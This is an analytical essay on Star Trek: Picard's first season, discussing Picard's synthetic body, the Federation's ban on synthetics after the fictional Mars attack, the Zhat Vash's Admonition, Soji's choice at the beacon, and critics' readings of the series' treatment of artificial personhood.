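Chabon told The Hollywood Reporter, in remarks that TrekCore also collected, that if synthetics have a right to exist and Picard is willing to die for that principle, the writers felt they had to follow through and have him die for it. Like Goldsman, Chabon meant Picard's return as a test for viewers, and Norgard quotes him as saying that an android Picard "has to be Picard still".

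A fan asked whether a synthetic body would trouble Picard after what the Borg had done to him. According to TrekToday, Chabon thought it might well liberate him, "since it was never violated". He added that the body had been grown organically, so it isn't a machine in the way Borg technology is. Norgard also considers whether the death of the body the Borg assimilated might let Picard leave Locutus behind.

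Hugh's patience on the Artifact probably does more for Picard than a new body could. When Picard touches his cheek in front of the picture of Locutus, he is remembering with his body as well as his mind, and a new face might make that easier to bear. But he panics on the walkway more than thirty years after surgeons removed his implants, and his memories of the Borg move into the new body with everything else, as they must if he is to be the same man.

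Norgard objects that the series never answered that question. Chabon had promised, in comments carried by JoBlo, that the new body would be part of Picard's way of thinking from then on, but she writes that the later seasons hardly mention it and that the third returns to his old trauma. The second season did at least pursue the idea that the Borg can change, as Jurati merges with a Borg queen and founds a collective that takes only willing members. The third brought back a queen who wants revenge. Its plot depends on Picard's original corpse, which his enemies steal because the Borg had altered the brain.

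## The ban on synthetics

Soji escapes the Artifact, but she can't simply ask the Federation to protect her, because it banned synthetics fourteen years earlier. The season doesn't reveal who brought about the ban until its eighth episode.

### The attack on Mars

In 2385 the Federation had a synthetic workforce. Maddox and his colleagues at the Daystrom Institute had designed a model called the A500, and many A500s did manual labour at Utopia Planitia, the Martian shipyards where Starfleet was building its Romulan rescue fleet. According to Memory Alpha, an A500 could tear titanium apart with its bare hands and was good at following instructions, but it couldn't interact meaningfully with people, and some of its human colleagues felt uneasy around it.

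On 5 April of that year, a group of A500s attacked and destroyed the shipyards and the rescue fleet, killing more than 92,000 people. Gases in the Martian atmosphere caught fire and were still burning over a decade later. The official inquiry blamed a fatal error in the A500s' operating system.

At least fourteen members of the Federation threatened to secede, and Starfleet called off its rescue of the Romulans. Picard also opposed the ban on synthetics, but he had offered to resign to try to save the rescue. According to the Logbook's *The End Is The Beginning*, Starfleet accepted his offer and discharged Raffi as well.

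### What the ban covers

The third episode has the plainest statement of the ban's terms, which Norgard quotes: "all active units are dismantled. And all research is halted." The ban also forbids creating new synthetics, according to Memory Alpha. The halt to research can't be total, because Jurati still works at the Daystrom Institute in 2399, where she can work on theory and run simulations but can't build anything.

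None of this mentions a synthetic who lives as a person, and the Federation may have thought it had none after Data's death. In the finale, once the ban has been lifted, Soji remarks that she is free to travel, which implies that the ban had covered her existence as well as the work of making her. No character says what the authorities would have done if they had caught her.

Holograms, projected figures run by a computer program, remain legal. Rios crews La Sirena with several of them, all copies of himself, and no one suggests that he is breaking the law. According to TV Tropes, the series doesn't make clear whether the ban extends to holograms with minds of their own, such as the Doctor in *Voyager*.

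### What it cost

Riker and Troi's son, Thaddeus, died of a disease that doctors could once have cured. The treatment needed an active positronic matrix, the kind of artificial brain that Data had. The ban, which was meant to prevent another attack like the one on Mars, had left none running.

Rios's past includes another harm linked to the ban. He served on a Starfleet ship, the Ibn Majid, whose captain met two synthetic visitors, a man and a woman named Jana who looked exactly like Soji. Commodore Oh, the security chief who later recruited Jurati, ordered the captain to kill them. According to StarTrek.com's *Recap* of the eighth episode, his ship risked destruction if he refused. He obeyed, then killed himself, and Rios covered up the incident. Because Oh belonged to the Zhat Vash, her order isn't good evidence of what the law required. But it reached the captain through the ordinary chain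 of command, and the ban must have made it easier to give.

The ban also drove Maddox into hiding. This may have been its worst failure on its own terms, because the Federation had not yet learned how to make a synthetic with a mind like Data's. *Synthetic Diplomacy*, a blog post by the *Star Trek* role-playing game publisher Modiphius, interprets the season to mean that the Federation still had not worked this out fourteen years after the attack. Maddox did so on Coppelius, where nobody in the Federation could supervise him or knew that he had succeeded.

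### The Admonition

Raffi suspected from the start that Romulans had programmed the attack. Picard asked why they would destroy a fleet that was coming to save them, which *Recap* calls a reasonable question. The Zhat Vash were prepared to lose their own people to the supernova if it meant stopping synthetic life. They hijacked the A500s, and the Federation banned synthetics, as they had hoped.

Their reason is the Admonition, a message left on a planet called Aia, in a system with eight stars. Initiates of the order experience it, and most of them die or lose their minds. Those who can still function believe that an older civilisation developed artificial life past a certain threshold, and that something then arrived and destroyed it. Romulan legend also has a story about the end of the world, called Ganmadan. In the finale, Raffi asks Narek whether he takes it as prophecy, and he replies,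 "I believe it's history," according to Trek Report's *Et in Arcadia Ego, Part 2*.

The ninth episode reveals the rest of the message. On Coppelius, Picard's crew meet Sutra, a golden-skinned synthetic who has Soji's face and is the sister of the murdered Jana. Sutra suspects that the Admonition damages Romulans and humans because it was never meant for their brains. She uses a Vulcan mind-meld, a kind of telepathic contact, to read it in Jurati's mind and finds that it is addressed to synthetics.

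The message says that organic beings long for perfection and so create synthetic life, then try to destroy it when they notice that it doesn't age, fall ill or die. An alliance of synthetics beyond time and space is watching. It promises synthetic beings, "You will have our protection," tells them, "Your evolution will be their extinction," and says it will come if called.

The Zhat Vash therefore mistook whom the message was for, but they were right to fear it, since the help it offers includes killing everyone who isn't synthetic. Their more serious mistake was to believe that disaster follows once synthetics become advanced enough. In the full message, the alliance waits for synthetics to call, so the danger depends largely on whether any of them has a reason to.

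### Soji at the beacon

Sutra wants to make the call at once, because 218 Romulan warships are on their way to sterilise the planet. She frees Narek, a prisoner there, conspires with him to kill a synthetic named Saga, and uses the death to persuade the other synthetics that organics will never leave them alone. Picard offers to take them away on La Sirena and plead their case to the Federation. Altan Soong points out that the Federation ignored him the last time, and the synthetics lock Picard up.

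Soji goes along with the plan. She tells Picard that organics decide whether her people live or die, and that she has no choice. He calls this "a failure of imagination" and begs her not to become the monster the Romulans fear. Even after Soong discovers what Sutra did and disables her, Soji keeps building the beacon. When Rios throws a grenade at it, she catches the grenade and hurls it into the sky, where it explodes harmlessly.

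By then Picard has escaped with Jurati. He tells her that the synthetics are children who have had only "a couple of hermits and the fear of extermination" to teach them, and that he means to teach them by example. The two fly La Sirena at the Romulan fleet and distract it with illusory copies of the ship until a shot hits the real one. Soji sees this and still switches on the beacon. A hole opens in space above the planet.

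Starfleet then arrives under the command of Riker, who declares the planet a Federation protectorate and threatens to fire on the Romulans. Picard contacts Soji again and tells her she isn't the Destroyer. She reminds him that the Federation banned her kind. He answers that the Federation could have joined the Romulans if it had wanted the synthetics dead, and says he saved their lives so that they could save others in return. Mechanical tentacles begin to push through the hole. Soji smashes the controls, the hole closes, and the Romulans withdraw.

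Abigail Nussbaum's blog essay *One More Adventure* (2020) argues that the fleet changes Soji's mind and so robs her of a moral decision. The order of events partly supports this, because Picard's willingness to die wasn't enough to keep the beacon off. But the fleet alone doesn't persuade her either, since she has already seen it when she objects that these are the people who banned synthetics, and she acts only after Picard has answered her. It also isn't a moral failing to find a promise of protection more convincing when someone has come to keep it.

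Nussbaum's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Soji's choice to build the beacon puts her and the other synthetics beyond pity and seems to prove the bigots right. Before she started on it, Picard had offered an escape that was poor but obviously better than killing all organic life. DeCandido had a milder version of this worry a week before the finale, when he wrote in *I Noticed a Little Turbulence* that he was disappointed to find out the synthetics were evil.

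Soji does choose something terrible, and the script gives her too little time to reach that point believably. Her choice still doesn't prove the bigots right. The Zhat Vash killed 92,000 people on Mars, condemned countless Romulans by wrecking the rescue, and then set out to exterminate a whole settlement, yet nobody in the series concludes that organic life should be banned.

### Was there a case for the ban?

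If the inquiry had been right about the faulty code, it would have been sensible to shut down every A500 until engineers understood the fault, much as an airline grounds a type of aircraft after a crash. A pause in related research might have made sense too. But the Federation still had the ban fourteen years later, whereas an airline that grounds its aircraft expects to find the fault and fly them again.

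The comparison also assumes that the workers were equipment. If they had minds, the Federation killed all of them for what a few had done, without asking whether they were responsible. The Federation could easily skip that question because of the theory that a code error was to blame.

Nussbaum asks why everyone assumed the synthetics had gone wrong by themselves when hacking was far more plausible. In the story, Raffi did suspect hacking, but nobody listened. Oh's presence in Starfleet might explain why the inquiry failed, but the season doesn't show her interfering with it. Without such a scene, the Federation seems to have accepted the first explanation that suited its fears.

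A better defence of the ban is that synthetics could summon something that would wipe out organic life, and one group of them nearly did. The ban's supporters in the Federation couldn't have known this, but anyone who did know it in 2385 would have had a strong reason to stop Maddox.

However, the Zhat Vash largely created that danger themselves. Their attack led to the ban, which sent Maddox to Coppelius. Oh had Jana killed, which gave Sutra a personal reason to believe the worst of organics, and the Zhat Vash fleet made the synthetics desperate. Jurati carried the Admonition to Coppelius only because Oh had put it in her mind. Without the Zhat Vash, Sutra would have had no way to call the alliance and little reason to do so.

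Synthetics might still be dangerous even if people left them in peace. The message was on Aia long before the Federation existed, and some other synthetic might have found it and answered out of ambition. Nussbaum notes that the danger remains at the end of the season, since any synthetic could make the same call and one community was willing to. She calls the situation untenable. But a new ban would hardly help, because the Coppelius synthetics were all built under the old one, and the message tells synthetics to call when their makers try to destroy them.

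Norgard compares this pattern with Hesiod's *Theogony*, an ancient Greek poem about the origins of the gods. Kronos, who overthrew his own father, swallows his children so that none of them can replace him, but his son Zeus overthrows him anyway. She points out that older generations hand the fear down, which fits the Zhat Vash well, since Narek, his sister and their aunt all belong to the order. In her reading, Picard and Soji break the cycle when Soji trusts him enough to close the beacon.

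Damien Williams, on the blog *A Future Worth Thinking About*, agrees with half of the Admonition. People have often told stories in which they create new life, become afraid of it and try to destroy it. He thinks the other half, that the new life must therefore kill its makers, is a self-fulfilling myth, and he wanted the season to question it properly. Soji rejects the idea, but she does so in a few seconds, with warships overhead.

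### "Disposable people"

The Federation had already held a hearing on whether it could own an artificial person. In "The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *The Next Generation*, Maddox wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more like him. TV Obsessive notes that Data doesn't object to copies in principle. Data doubts that Maddox knows what he is doing and fears losing what makes his memories his own. When Data tries to resign from Starfleet, Maddox argues that he can't because he is property.

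Riker, forced to argue Maddox's side, removes Data's hand in court and then switches him off. Picard replies that humans are machines too, of a different type, and that parents also create their children. He shows the court the items of no practical use that Data had packed when he resigned: his medals, a book from Picard, and a small hologram of a dead crewmate Data had been close to. Maddox's three tests for sentience are intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Picard gets him to accept that Data passes the first two, but the court never settles whether he is conscious.

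The judge, Phillipa Louvois, rules that Data is a machine but not Starfleet's property. She says she doesn't know whether he has a soul, or whether she has one, and that he must be free to explore the question himself. Some scholars take the ruling to extend personhood to artificial beings, but Norgard is right that it never clearly does so. It means that Starfleet can't own Data, but it doesn't settle whether he is a person or what rights later androids have.

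Before Picard makes his case, Guinan, the ship's bartender, asks him to imagine "an army of Datas, all disposable", doing work that nobody else wants. She speaks of "whole generations of disposable people", and Picard realises that she is talking about slavery.

Norgard and Den of Geek's *Why Does the Federation Seem to Want Slaves?* both see the Mars workers as this warning come true. The A500s have Data's pale skin and golden eyes, and the man who had wanted to copy Data helped to design them. Den of Geek says the humans keep them in what amount to cupboards, insult them and work them without reward, and it calls their dismantling genocide.

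Whether the A500s were slaves depends on whether they had minds, and the season offers little evidence that they did. Modiphius' reading that the Federation couldn't yet make sentient synthetics suggests that the A500s were much simpler than Data. Designers who took Guinan seriously might have deliberately kept them too simple to suffer, so that they wouldn't be slaves. But there is no sign that anyone checked whether they had minds. Louvois faced the same uncertainty about Data and gave him the benefit of the doubt after a hearing. The A500s got no hearing before they went to Mars or before the Federation dismantled them.

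In a reply to a reader of her essay, Nussbaum argues that the season should have explored whether anyone may enslave intelligent beings just because they were made for a job, rather than whether synthetics are good or evil. The finale makes this problem worse by tying synthetics' legal status to their innocence. According to Memory Alpha, the Federation repeals the ban because Picard has proved that an outside force hijacked the workers, which clears synthetics of the attack. The season never addresses whether they would have deserved the same legal status if a few had been guilty.

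### Has the Federation changed?

Viewers don't see the Federation debate the ban or vote to end it. They learn that it has ended from Soji's one remark about being free to travel. Nussbaum complains that the Federation has been fixed offscreen, and that Oh's guilt shifts the blame from a frightened society to an outside agitator. This is the best criticism of the season's politics, because although the Zhat Vash staged the attack, the Federation chose to respond with a ban and kept it for fourteen years.

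Chabon didn't accept that the Federation had fallen. In answers to fans that TrekCore collected just before the seventh episode, he said it was still home to trillions of safe, housed and educated citizens. Starfleet had behaved badly during the crisis "in Picard's eyes", but Admiral Clancy, who refuses Picard's request for a ship, thinks he was unrealistic and even dangerous. Chabon said she might be right, or they might both be right and both wrong.

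That is a fair defence of the decision about the Romulans, made when Starfleet had lost its fleet and the Federation was in danger of breaking up. It is a weaker defence of the ban. Chabon measures the Federation by how its citizens live, and synthetics weren't citizens, so the Federation could meet that standard while dismantling them.

The ban's exclusion of holograms is arbitrary. In the *Voyager* episode "Author, Author" (2001), an arbiter lets the Doctor keep control of a story he has written but won't rule that he is a person. The episode ends with other holograms of his type working in a mine. Williams argues that if the Federation fears artificial minds, it should fear holograms even more. An ordinary ship's computer once created a brilliant and fully conscious one, Professor Moriarty, because a crewman asked for an opponent who could beat Data. Nussbaum finds the legal distinction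 "positively arcane", and adds that nobody wonders what Rios's holograms would say if they had a choice about working for him. The ban most likely covered androids because androids had attacked Mars, which is an understandable response to a massacre but not a principled reason to exclude holograms.

Williams also thinks the ending accepts the Coppelius synthetics as "Some Of The Good Ones", a familiar kind of gentle bigotry. This criticism is a little unfair as a description of the law, since Soji says the ban on synthetics has been lifted, with no exceptions. It fits the story better, because the synthetics win Starfleet's protection through Picard's friendship and the Federation never has to deal with a synthetic nobody likes.

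Rosen suspects that Soji turns against the beings who come through the hole in space partly because they are snakelike and faceless, and she can't recognise herself in them. Rosen calls the moment "the opposite of a mirror". On this reading, the season extends kinship only to synthetics who look human. Soji has a stronger reason to shut the beings out, since they are coming to kill everyone she has just decided to trust. But the makers chose to give them tentacles, which made her decision much easier for viewers to accept than if they had looked like Data.
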